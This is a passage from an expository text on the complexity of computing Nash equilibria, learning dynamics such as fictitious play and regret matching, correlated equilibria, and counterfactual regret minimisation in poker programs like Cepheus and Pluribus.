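A 3-SAT algorithm can solve End-of-Line. To check whether a vertex x is an end, we run each circuit twice, to compute P(S(x)) and S(P(x)). We can write this as a 3-SAT formula with one variable for each gate in these runs and a few clauses that force the gate to work correctly. The number of variables is proportional to the number of gates. We then fix the variables one at a time, asking after each choice whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable. This finds an end with at most one call per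 variable, so the total time for circuits with n gates is

2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))).

That is less than 2^(cn) for every c above zero, once n is large enough, so a version of the hypothesis that requires 2^(Ω(n)) steps, with n the number of gates, appears to be false. Rubinstein's version appears to be unaffected, because n/log n, for example, is smaller than the new exponent. Deng and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Rubinstein's version, noting that the original formulation already allows savings of this kind.

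| What measures the size | Time required | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gates, n | 2^(Ω(n)) | Appears to be false |
| Size of the circuits, n, ignoring logarithmic factors | 2^(Ω̃(n)) | Appears to survive |
| Number of bits in a vertex's name, b | 2^(Ω(b)) | Not affected |

The last version is not affected because the circuits may have many more than b gates. If they have b² gates, the 3-SAT formula has about b² variables, and trying all 2ᵇ vertices would be quicker. Computational Complexity describes the same limitation for the travelling salesman problem, where translating into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

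Rubinstein's lower bound would also weaken gradually if End-of-Line had a faster algorithm. An algorithm running in time about 2^(n^0.9) would reduce the bound from about N^(log N) to about N^((log N)^0.8), which is still more than polynomial. A polynomial-time method for every fixed error would give an algorithm for End-of-Line running in time about 2^(√n), so the case against such a method doesn't need the full strength of ETH for PPAD.

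### Errors that shrink as the game grows

The sampling method takes time N^(O(log N/ε²)), so halving the error multiplies the exponent by four. Golowich's *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* shows that this running time is nearly optimal if both PCP for PPAD and ETH for PPAD hold. Under those assumptions, no algorithm can take time N^((log N/ε²)^(1−c)) for any fixed c above zero. The result requires ε to shrink slowly towards zero as N grows and to stay well above 1/√N.

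Ordinary birthday repetition gives an exponent of only log N/ε. Suppose each lawyer has m clients and represents them in blocks of k. A given pair of opponents is in the two chosen blocks with probability k²/m², and there are about 3m such pairs, so the clients' payoffs shrink to about k²/m of their original size. A constant error among the clients is detectable only if ε is at most about k²/m, so k must be about √(εm). The number of actions N is about 2ᵏ, ignoring logarithmic factors, so m is about (log N)²/ε. If the original game takes 2ᵐ steps to solve, the two-player game takes N^(log N/ε).

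Golowich gives the lawyers blocks of different sizes, h for the first and t for the second, with h much larger than t and h × t about equal to m. Two such blocks contain a roughly constant number of opposing pairs. The first lawyer gets only about 2ᵗ carefully chosen combinations of choices per block, because allowing all 2ʰ would take too many actions. Mixtures of these combinations can express any set of client strategies, but they scale down each client's preference between two actions by a factor of about √(t/h), or t/√m. So ε can be as large as t/√m. Since log N is about t, m is about (log N)²/ε², which gives the stronger bound.

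The other half of the paper proves a similar bound for *free games*, in which a referee asks two cooperating players independent random questions. The task is to estimate the players' best chance of giving acceptable answers. This proof assumes ETH, which a new algorithm refuted the month after the paper appeared. However, the proof seems to need only that 3-SAT has no algorithm with an exponent of n^(1−c) for some fixed c, and the new algorithm is not that fast.

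### A fixed number of players above two

With k players and a full payoff table, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of 1 − 1/k. Better guarantees are known for small k, such as about 1/2 for three players, but every known guarantee approaches 1 as the number of players grows. Any choice of strategies has an error of at most 1, so a guarantee of 1 is worthless.

Deng and colleagues showed that this is probably unavoidable. For any error below 1, such as 0.99, they convert the problem of finding an equilibrium with a small error in a two-player game into finding a 0.99-equilibrium in a game with C players, where C is a constant that does not depend on the number of actions. The conversion takes polynomial time and needs no unproven assumption. If polynomial-time algorithms could guarantee an error of 0.99 for every fixed number of players, we could find an ε-equilibrium of any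 two-player game in polynomial time for every fixed ε. By Rubinstein's theorem, that would contradict ETH for PPAD.

The new game works like a contest with several rounds, though everyone chooses only once, at the start:

1. Each player submits a list with one entry per round. An entry names an action for each player of the original game.
2. In each round, the current entries determine mixed strategies for the original game. The rules score each entry by how well its actions do against these strategies.
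3. A filter reduces the weight of low-scoring lists until the total weight has fallen by a fixed proportion.
4. A player earns 1 if their list never loses any weight, and 0 otherwise.

If each round removes a tenth of the weight, the players' average payoff after 50 rounds is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If many entries in every round score well below the best possible one, the filter has enough bad lists to cut, and a player who submits the best entry for every round almost certainly survives and earns nearly 1. Players could then gain more than 0.99 on average by switching, which is impossible at a 0.99-equilibrium. So in at least one round, nearly all the entries score close to the maximum, and the mixed strategies in that round are an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

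The game needs many players so that one player's switch hardly affects the scores. The conclusion holds even if a fixed fraction of the players, as high as 99%, may ignore their payoffs entirely, although C must then be larger. At an error of 0.99, hardness can only begin above 100 players, because the guarantee of 1 − 1/k covers games with 100 or fewer. Deng and colleagues' construction may need far more players, and they leave open how many are necessary.

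## Whether repeated play finds an equilibrium

All the methods so far start from the complete payoff table, but people who play the same game many times may know only their own payoffs and what the others have done. If simple learning rules still led them to an equilibrium, the difficulty of computing one would matter less. Simple rules do lead to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in other games they reliably lead only to correlated equilibria. Several theorems also limit what any learning rule can achieve.

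### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a way to solve zero-sum games. After an arbitrary first round, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. The method outputs both players' frequencies as a pair of mixed strategies, rather than their latest actions.

If play in the running example starts at row 1 and column 1, both players repeat those actions forever. If it starts at row 2 and column 2, play circles the lower mixed equilibrium. After 40 rounds, with ties going to the lower-numbered action, the frequencies are (0, 0.35, 0.65) and (0.425, 0.575), compared with (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3) at the equilibrium.

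The argument that the frequencies approach equilibrium in a zero-sum game uses two totals. After t rounds, U is the most that any single row would have earned against the columns played so far, and V is the least that any single column would have lost against the rows played so far. The column player's frequencies limit the row player to at most an average of U/t per round, and the row player's frequencies guarantee at least V/t. The gap (U − V)/t is never negative, and it is zero only when the frequencies form an equilibrium.

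While the players stay at row i and column j, each round adds aᵢⱼ to both row i's total, which is the largest, and column j's total, which is the smallest. So U − V stays the same while t grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. But the players notice a change of leader one round late, so each switch can increase U − V a little. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the gap still goes to zero, using an induction that removes one row or column at a time.

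Her proof guarantees only that the gap shrinks like t^(−1/(m+n−2)) in an m-by-n game. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a faster rate, 1/√t. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted a version of this conjecture in which an adversary breaks ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gave a 10-by-10 game with no ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3).

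Fictitious play can converge even more slowly, as Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/k). When k is 8, each player has 76 actions, and reducing the gap to a tenth takes about 10⁸ times as many rounds. They developed the games with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the construction in the proof language Lean.

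If a zero-sum game has many equilibria, the frequencies may also keep moving among them without converging to one. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives examples in which this happens under every tie-breaking rule.

### Shapley's cycle

Fictitious play also finds an equilibrium in every 2-by-2 game, as Berger notes, and in games like the running example, where one player has two actions. In 1964 Shapley showed that it can fail when both players have three actions. In his game, the row player wants to choose the same number as the column player, while the column player wants to play column 3 against row 1, column 1 against row 2, and column 2 against row 3.

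| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose every action with probability 1/3. Suppose fictitious play starts at row 1, column 1, and a player who faces a tie keeps the same action. The first ten runs are as follows.

| Row, column | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
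|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 29 | 44 | 66 | 98 |

The run at row 1, column 3 lasted 44 rounds. The row player leaves row 1 only when column 3 has overtaken column 1 in the count. When the preceding run at row 1, column 1 began, columns 1 and 2 were almost level, which is why the row player had just moved from row 2 to row 1. Column 2 was ahead of column 3 by about 12, the length of the run at row 2, column 2, so column 1 was ahead of column 3 by about the same amount. The run at row 1, column 1 then added 29 to that lead. Column 3 had to make up the whole lead, plus three rounds because a player switches only when another action is strictly better, which gives 12 + 29 + 3 = 44.

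From the seventh run on, the length of each run is the sum of the lengths one and three runs earlier, plus three. The ratio of successive lengths therefore approaches the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1, about 1.466. Each run at row 1, column 1 eventually becomes almost ten times as long as the previous run there, so the frequencies never settle, and the share of each action keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. Shapley proved that play also fails to converge in a whole class of games with similar payoffs, whatever the tie-breaking rule, so the failure does not depend on a numerical coincidence.

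However, the players together earn 1 per round, more than the 2/3 they would earn at the equilibrium, because they only ever visit the six cells where one of them earns 1.

### Regret over time

In repeated play, a player's *average regret* is how much more per round the player would have earned by always choosing the best single action, with the opponents' play unchanged. Low average regret for both players is enough to solve a zero-sum game. Let g be the row player's average payoff so far, and let r and s be the row and column players' average regrets. The best fixed row would have earned g + r, so the row player can average at most g + r against the column player's frequencies of play. Likewise, the row player's frequencies guarantee an average of at least g − s. These bounds differ by r + s, so neither player's regret at this pair of strategies can exceed r + s.

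Average regret goes to zero in Shapley's game too. During a run at row 1, column 1, the row player earns 1 per round, and always playing row 1 would earn the same. During a run at row 1, column 3, the row player earns 0, and so would always playing row 1. The row player's total regret can therefore grow only at a switch, and switches become rare. The same is true of the column player.

Yet the players' separate frequencies are far from an equilibrium. At the end of a long run of play at row 1, column 1, they are close to (0.41, 0.41, 0.19) and (0.59, 0.28, 0.13). If the players drew independently from these, the row player would have a regret of about 0.22. The frequencies leave out how the players' actions were correlated, an omission that wouldn't matter in a zero-sum game.

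An opponent who can predict the moves of a player using fictitious play can make that player's average regret large. *Regret matching* avoids this by choosing actions at random. For each action k, the player records the total Rₖ by which always playing k would have beaten the player's actual choices, counting negative totals as zero. The player then picks each action with probability proportional to its total, or picks arbitrarily if all the totals are zero.

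The guarantee follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Let p be the player's probabilities and uₖ the next payoff of action k. Before we reset negative totals to zero, the expected change in Rₖ is uₖ − Σ pⱼuⱼ. Because p is proportional to R,

Σ Rₖ(uₖ − Σ pⱼuⱼ) = 0,

so the expected change is at right angles to R. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the squared length of R therefore grows by at most n per round on average. After t rounds the length is typically at most about √(nt), and the average regret about √(n/t), whatever the opponents do. With three actions, 30,000 rounds bring this to 0.01. Solvers for large poker games build on this rule.

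### Coarse correlated and correlated equilibria

Let ψ(s) be the fraction of rounds in which the players chose the combination of actions s. Player i's average regret for not always playing k is

Σ ψ(s)[uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)],

where uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) is i's payoff from k against the other players' actions in s. A distribution ψ is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if this sum is at most zero for every player i and action k. So if every player's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This is true in every finite game.

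We can picture a mediator who draws a combination of actions from ψ and privately recommends to each player their action in it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. In a *correlated equilibrium*, no player gains by disobeying after hearing it either. The condition is the same as for a coarse correlated equilibrium, except that it must hold for each recommended action j, and we sum only over the combinations in which player i plays j. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

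Shapley's cycle satisfies the first condition in the limit but not the second. At the end of a long stretch of play at row 1, column 1, the row player has chosen row 1 in about 59% of the rounds in which the column player chose column 1, and row 2 in the rest. If the column player had chosen column 3 instead of column 1 in all of these rounds, its average payoff in them would have been 0.59 rather than 0.41.

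To reach correlated equilibria, players must avoid regret for such swaps. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a version of regret matching that does this:

1. Let j be the action you played last.
2. For every other action k, compute how much higher your average payoff would be if you had played k each time you played j. Count a negative figure as zero.
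3. Switch to k with probability equal to this figure divided by a large constant. Otherwise, play j again.

If all players follow this procedure, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. Players need to know their own payoffs and the history of play, but not each other's payoffs. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a variant in which each player knows only their available actions and the payoffs they have received, and doesn't need to know how many opponents there are.

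### A linear program for chicken

A linear program can also find a correlated equilibrium directly. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability of row i and column j:

maximise Σ pᵢⱼ(aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ) subject to

- Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(aᵢⱼ − aₖⱼ) ≥ 0 for all rows i and k
- Σᵢ pᵢⱼ(bᵢⱼ − bᵢₖ) ≥ 0 for all columns j and k
- Σ pᵢⱼ = 1 and every pᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

This linear program maximizes the total payoff, but it could maximize any other weighted sum of the pᵢⱼ. Its constraints are linear because the unknowns are joint probabilities. A Nash equilibrium also requires pᵢⱼ = xᵢyⱼ, which reintroduces the products that ruled out a linear program earlier.

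In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. These are the payoffs in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **Dare** | 1, −5 | −10, −10 |

SD is the cell where the row player swerves and the column player dares, and the other cells are named the same way. A row player told to swerve would gain 1 by daring if the column player swerves and lose 5 if the column player dares, so obeying is best if 5p(SD) ≥ p(SS). A row player told to dare should obey if p(DS) ≥ 5p(DD). The column player's constraints are 5p(DS) ≥ p(SS) and p(SD) ≥ 5p(DD).

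The best solution is p(SS) = 5/7, p(SD) = p(DS) = 1/7 and p(DD) = 0, which gives each driver −4/7, or about −0.57. Adding the two constraints on swerving gives p(SS) ≤ 2.5(p(SD) + p(DS)), so at least 2/7 of the probability outside DD must go to SD and DS. The drivers lose 4 between them in each of those outcomes and 20 in a crash, so no solution can have a total higher than −8/7, which this one reaches.

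Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves, and their payoffs total −4. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of −5/6. A mediator can make both drivers better off than in the mixed equilibrium.

### What the looser target gives up

Correlated equilibria generally need a shared signal. Each driver above swerves with probability 6/7, but if the drivers chose independently with that probability, they would sometimes crash, and each would gain by daring instead. The common history can serve as the signal in repeated play, but strangers who meet only once may not have one.

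The set of correlated equilibria is often large, and learning rules may not settle on any member of it. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's swap procedure, the distance between the joint frequencies of play and this set goes to zero, but the frequencies either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or are outside the set infinitely often.

Coarse correlated equilibria can even involve actions that make no sense. Take a symmetric game in which each player has these payoffs.

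| Own action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A is better than C whatever the opponent does. But suppose both players always choose the same action, and each of A, B and C comes up a third of the time. Each player earns 2/3 on average, and always playing A would earn 2/3 too, so nobody has any regret. In a correlated equilibrium this cannot happen, because a player told to play C would switch to A. (With only two actions per player, as in chicken, the two definitions coincide.)

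### When players do not use each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibria in every game. A rule is *uncoupled* if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. This is a natural restriction, and fictitious play and regret matching both satisfy it.

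Their example has three players in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to choose a different action from the next player. Player i earns aᵢ for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 if their actions match. In the only equilibrium, the player after i chooses the first action with probability aᵢ/(aᵢ + 1), which makes player i indifferent between the two actions. If all the aᵢ are 1, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

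Changing only player 3's payoff a₃ moves player 1's equilibrium probability from 1/2 to some nearby y and leaves the other two at 1/2. A rule that converges in the new game must keep all three players at rest at (y, 1/2, 1/2). Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule also keeps player 1 at rest at that point in the original game, where player 1's equilibrium probability is 1/2. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3, so in the original game no player corrects a small error in their own probability when the other two are at 1/2.

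The matrix that describes how small deviations evolve therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. The growth rates of the deviations add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero. Stable convergence requires all the growth rates to be negative, so it cannot occur here.

The theorem assumes that play moves smoothly and deterministically in continuous time, depends only on current strategies, and converges exponentially fast near the equilibrium. It also requires the rule to work for all games close to the original. It applies whether or not players try to improve their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in special classes such as zero-sum and potential games. Other uncoupled rules stay close to Nash equilibria most of the time but keep leaving them.

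### A topological obstacle

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (*Nash, Conley, and Computation*, 2022) allow players to use all the payoffs and unlimited computing power. They require only that the players' strategies change continuously and deterministically, based on current strategies alone. Their main example is a game by Kohlberg and Mertens.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
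| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria form a closed six-sided loop through the cells (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1), with one player mixing two actions along each side. The set of all strategy profiles is a solid body without holes. If every starting point flowed to the loop and no other long-run behaviour existed, the motion would eventually press the whole body into a thin tube around the loop. This is impossible, because any closed curve in the body can shrink to a point, but a curve that follows the loop all the way round cannot do so while staying inside the tube. So some starting points must never reach an equilibrium, or the motion must be able to cycle in some other way.

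This game is degenerate, and Milionis and colleagues show that exact convergence is possible in every nondegenerate game. They pick one equilibrium and make every profile move straight towards it at a speed proportional to the sum of the players' regrets, so the motion stops only at equilibria. They also extend the impossibility to ε-equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09 with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. This extension holds for a range of nearby games, most of them nondegenerate.

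Their notion of convergence is strict, because it treats the whole loop as a single destination. Biggar and colleagues point out that moving straight towards a chosen equilibrium works in every game if each starting point only has to approach some equilibrium. But this rule is unsatisfying as a theory of learning, because the players must already know an equilibrium.

### Rules that are easy to follow

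That objection led Biggar and colleagues, in February 2026, to ask whether a convergent rule can be easy to compute at each step, even if it needs exponentially many steps. They proved three results about this:

- **Moving straight to one equilibrium.** If players could compute this motion in polynomial time, P would equal PPAD. The direction at a single point gives a line through an equilibrium. Along a line the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities in one unknown, which a computer can solve quickly.
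- **Dividing the space among equilibria.** Another convergent rule cuts the space into slabs and directs each towards its own equilibrium. A fast version would give a fast randomised test for whether a game has more than one equilibrium, and hence fast randomised algorithms for all of NP.
- **A measure of progress.** Suppose a fast rule came with a quickly computable quantity that falls at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. Then every problem in PPAD would also be a local search problem, in which one improves a solution step by step. Complexity theorists write this as PPAD = CLS and generally doubt it.

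Their general conjecture, that any convergent rule with quickly computable steps would imply P = PPAD, is open. It would be hard to prove by the usual method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries its step at chosen points. Unless P = PPAD, an opponent can answer every query with a step that is quick to compute without the rule, and then extend the answers to a convergent rule.

### Local equilibria

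In games where payoffs can curve as a player's own strategy changes, an ordinary equilibrium may not exist. Researchers often look instead for a local equilibrium, where no player can gain at a positive rate by slightly changing their own strategy. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) found a topological obstacle here too. They give a zero-sum game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is a quadratic polynomial. Its local equilibria form a loop of six edges, plus one isolated point.

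The theorem shows that no continuous deterministic rule, including one with limited memory or changing step sizes, can both leave every local equilibrium fixed and bring all starting points uniformly close to the full set of local equilibria. For approximate local equilibria, the same result holds across a range of nearby games. The theorem does not cover random or discontinuous rules, rules that aim for one selected equilibrium, or rules that keep moving along the set.

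No continuous rule can meet this requirement when the target consists of separate pieces. Such a rule keeps a connected space connected, so it cannot send the whole space into two separate pieces while holding both fixed. The isolated point therefore rules out such convergence in this game, even without the loop. The running example has three isolated equilibria, so no continuous rule can meet the requirement there either. The loop matters when the target is in one piece.

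### Whether equilibrium is a good forecast

Kamal Jain argued that if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, neither can a market. This well-known remark answers defenders of Nash equilibrium, who often meet computational objections by saying that the players will eventually reach one. Papadimitriou and his co-authors agree with Jain, and in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* they ask that a forecast of behaviour be efficiently computable as well as natural and available in every game. If players quickly reached equilibrium, and each player's reasoning were easy to simulate, then a computer could simulate the whole process, which would give a fast algorithm for finding the equilibrium. By this standard, correlated equilibrium is a better forecast, since linear programs and simple learning rules both find it.

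One reply is that the hardness results concern the worst games. The known hard games are highly artificial, and large random games are usually much easier. There is a similar contrast in learning. No simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every generic game that has one, but *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are enough players, one simple rule does so in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games. This weakens any general claim that players cannot find equilibria, but it doesn't show that they find them in a particular market, because real markets are not random games.

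Real games also have structure, such as a potential or a chain of dominated actions, that can lead players to an equilibrium. But players may still take a long time to reach it. Improving moves can take exponentially long in some congestion games, as we saw, and fictitious play can be extremely slow even in zero-sum games. Daskalakis and Pan note that Luce and Raiffa once used fictitious play to explain how ordinary players might come to play a zero-sum equilibrium. They consider their own slow examples a reason to doubt that explanation.

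Another defence of equilibrium is that it can explain why play stays the same, even if it doesn't explain how play got there. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that players who know one another's strategies and their own payoffs can tell whether they have a reason to change. Uncoupled rules use the same information but don't reliably reach equilibrium. A convention such as driving on the right can therefore persist even if no general procedure would have found it. Neither PPAD-hardness nor the impossibility theorems count against this use of equilibrium, but it doesn't predict how people will play a new game.

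Repeated play also works better for pure equilibria than for mixed ones. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that, in almost all games, no equilibrium that involves mixing is even locally stable under any of a large family of regret-minimising rules. Two of the three equilibria in the running example involve mixing.

In experiments where pairs of people repeatedly played 3-by-3 games designed to test Shapley's cycle, they chose each action about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts, even in a game where learning theory predicted instability. But their choices still cycled strongly from round to round, so the equilibrium was not a good forecast of what they would do next.

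Biggar and colleagues propose defining what a game means by where players end up from each starting point, rather than by its equilibria. They assume that play follows the replicator dynamic, in which actions that earn more than average become more common. They conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute these destinations, but nobody has proved it.

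## Large games in practice

A computer can play every side of a game against itself, so regret matching and similar learning rules also work as solvers. They are especially useful when the payoff table is too large to write down. With n players and m actions each, the table has mⁿ cells with n payoffs in each, or n·mⁿ numbers. With ten actions each, six players need six million numbers and twenty players need 2 × 10²¹.

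A two-player game with several moves can also be too large, because a pure strategy must name an action for every situation that could arise. In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Player 1 passes or bets one more chip. If player 1 passes, player 2 may pass or bet. If either player bets, the other must either call by adding a chip or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

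An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. For example, a player who holds the 2 and faces a bet doesn't know whether the opponent has the 1 or the 3. Each player has six information sets with two actions at each, so each has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, and the table has 64² = 4,096 cells. But the game can end in only 30 ways, since there are six deals and five betting sequences. With thirteen cards instead of three, there would be 780 endings and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ cells.

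Real poker is far larger. According to Nebel and Mattmüller's *Game Theory*, two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10¹⁴ information sets, and a no-limit version has 10¹⁶¹.

### The sequence form

*Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) describes a game by sequences of a player's own moves instead of by pure strategies. This description, called the sequence form, is proportional in size to the game tree. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards, player 1 has four sequences for each card: bet, pass, pass then call, and pass then fold. With the empty sequence, that makes 13, and player 2 also has 13. The 13-by-13 payoff matrix has only 30 nonzero entries, one for each ending of the game.

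The unknowns are the weights of the sequences. A weight is the product of the player's own probabilities along the sequence, so passing with probability 3/4 and then calling with probability 1/3 gives "pass then call" a weight of 1/4. For each card, the weights must satisfy

x(bet) + x(pass) = 1 and x(pass, call) + x(pass, fold) = x(pass).

These equations are linear, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's weights, whereas the original probabilities would have to be multiplied together. A linear program can therefore solve the game if it is zero-sum.

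In Kuhn poker, let w be player 1's expected payoff from all the hands that reach a given information set of player 2, counting the chance of each deal. Player 1 maximises the sum of the six w's, and each action of player 2 puts a limit on one of them. When player 2 holds the 2 and faces a bet, the limits are

- w ≤ (x₁ + x₃)/6 if player 2 folds
- w ≤ (2x₃ − 2x₁)/6 if player 2 calls,

where x₁ and x₃ are the weights of betting with the 1 and with the 3. The limits are equal when x₃ = 3x₁. Player 1 should therefore bet the 3 three times as often as bluffing with the 1, so that player 2 gains nothing by always calling or always folding with the 2.

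The sequence form requires players to remember their own earlier moves and everything they knew when they made them. It also works for two-player nonzero-sum games, where it can be used with path-following methods like Lemke–Howson. *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) reports experiments in which only the sequence form could handle larger games. The sequence form makes the input smaller, but finding an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard.

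### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Even a linear program of this size is too big for limit hold'em. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) needs only a few running totals for each information set. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain it with Kuhn poker. Each iteration has four steps:

1. For each action at each information set, compute the player's expected payoff from taking that action there and then following the current strategy.
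2. Subtract the expected payoff of the current mixture at that information set. The difference is the regret for not having taken the action.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that information set, and add the result to the action's running total.
4. For the next iteration, use regret matching: play the actions in proportion to their positive totals.

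Step 3 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the decision point, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. If that probability were included, a player who currently never passes would learn nothing about what to do after passing.

Suppose both players start by choosing each action with equal probability at every decision, and player 1 holds the 1, the worst card, at the first decision. Betting wins 1 if player 2 folds and loses 2 if player 2 calls, so it averages −1/2. Passing averages −5/4. The current mixture averages −7/8, so the regret is 3/8 for betting and −3/8 for passing. Player 1 gets this card a third of the time, so the total regrets become 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing.

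| Iteration | Probability of bluffing | Payoff from betting | Payoff from passing | Total for betting | Total for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −5/4 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1/8 | 5/24 |
| 3 | 3/8 | −2 | −1 | −1/12 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | | | | |

Player 1 always bluffs in iteration 2 because bluffing worked against an opponent who folded half the time. By then player 2 has learned to call with the 2 and the 3, so the bluff loses 2 chips. In equilibrium, player 1 bluffs with some fixed probability between 0 and 1/3. The current strategy can keep changing between iterations, and Neller and Lanctot warn that the *average* strategy over all iterations, not the current one, approaches an equilibrium. The average weights each iteration by the player's own probability of reaching the information set.

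The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games has two parts. First, a player's overall regret, the most the player could have gained by switching to another complete strategy, is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. Regret matching makes the average of each of these regrets over T iterations shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, so the player's overall average regret does too. Second, when both players have low average regret in such a game, their average strategies are close to equilibrium, as we saw for repeated play.

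A variant called CFR⁺ resets negative totals to zero after every iteration, so an action that did badly early on can recover sooner. In the table, the total for passing would restart from 0 instead of −1/8, and the probability of bluffing in iteration 3 would be 3/11 instead of 3/8. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from running CFR on graphics processors.

### Poker with two players

In 2015 the program Cepheus used CFR⁺ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, after 68 days on 4,800 processors. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, and a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from Cepheus. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

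No-limit hold'em is too large for this approach. Many programs, such as Libratus, first solve a simplified version that allows only a few bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. Nebel and Mattmüller say this leaves about 10¹² information sets. During play, the programs compute a finer strategy for the situation they are in. DeepStack instead works out its strategy during play by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating the value of what follows. Burch (2017) reports that it beat a group of 33 professionals. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Libratus used 100 processors in its 2017 matches against top professionals.

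Two-player programs have improved since then. In 2022 the commercial program GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands. That figure comes from the company's own *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which puts a strong professional's usual win rate at around 5 big blinds per hundred hands.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It first computed a strategy, called the *blueprint*, for the whole simplified game by playing against copies of itself with a version of CFR that samples hands. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

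Pluribus uses the blueprint directly for most of the first betting round. After that, it searches ahead from the current situation. Chess-style search fails when players have hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock appears to be as good as anything else if we assume the opponent will mix evenly, but an opponent who noticed would switch to paper. During its search, Pluribus therefore lets every player choose among four ways of continuing beyond the point where the search stops: the blueprint, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. It also plans for every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't reveal which one it has.

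Brown and Sandholm measured its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Players | Hands | Average win | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Pluribus and five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus and one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

The first result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which passes the study's one-sided test at the 5% level but would narrowly fail a two-sided test. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was better than these players, though they don't show precisely by how much.

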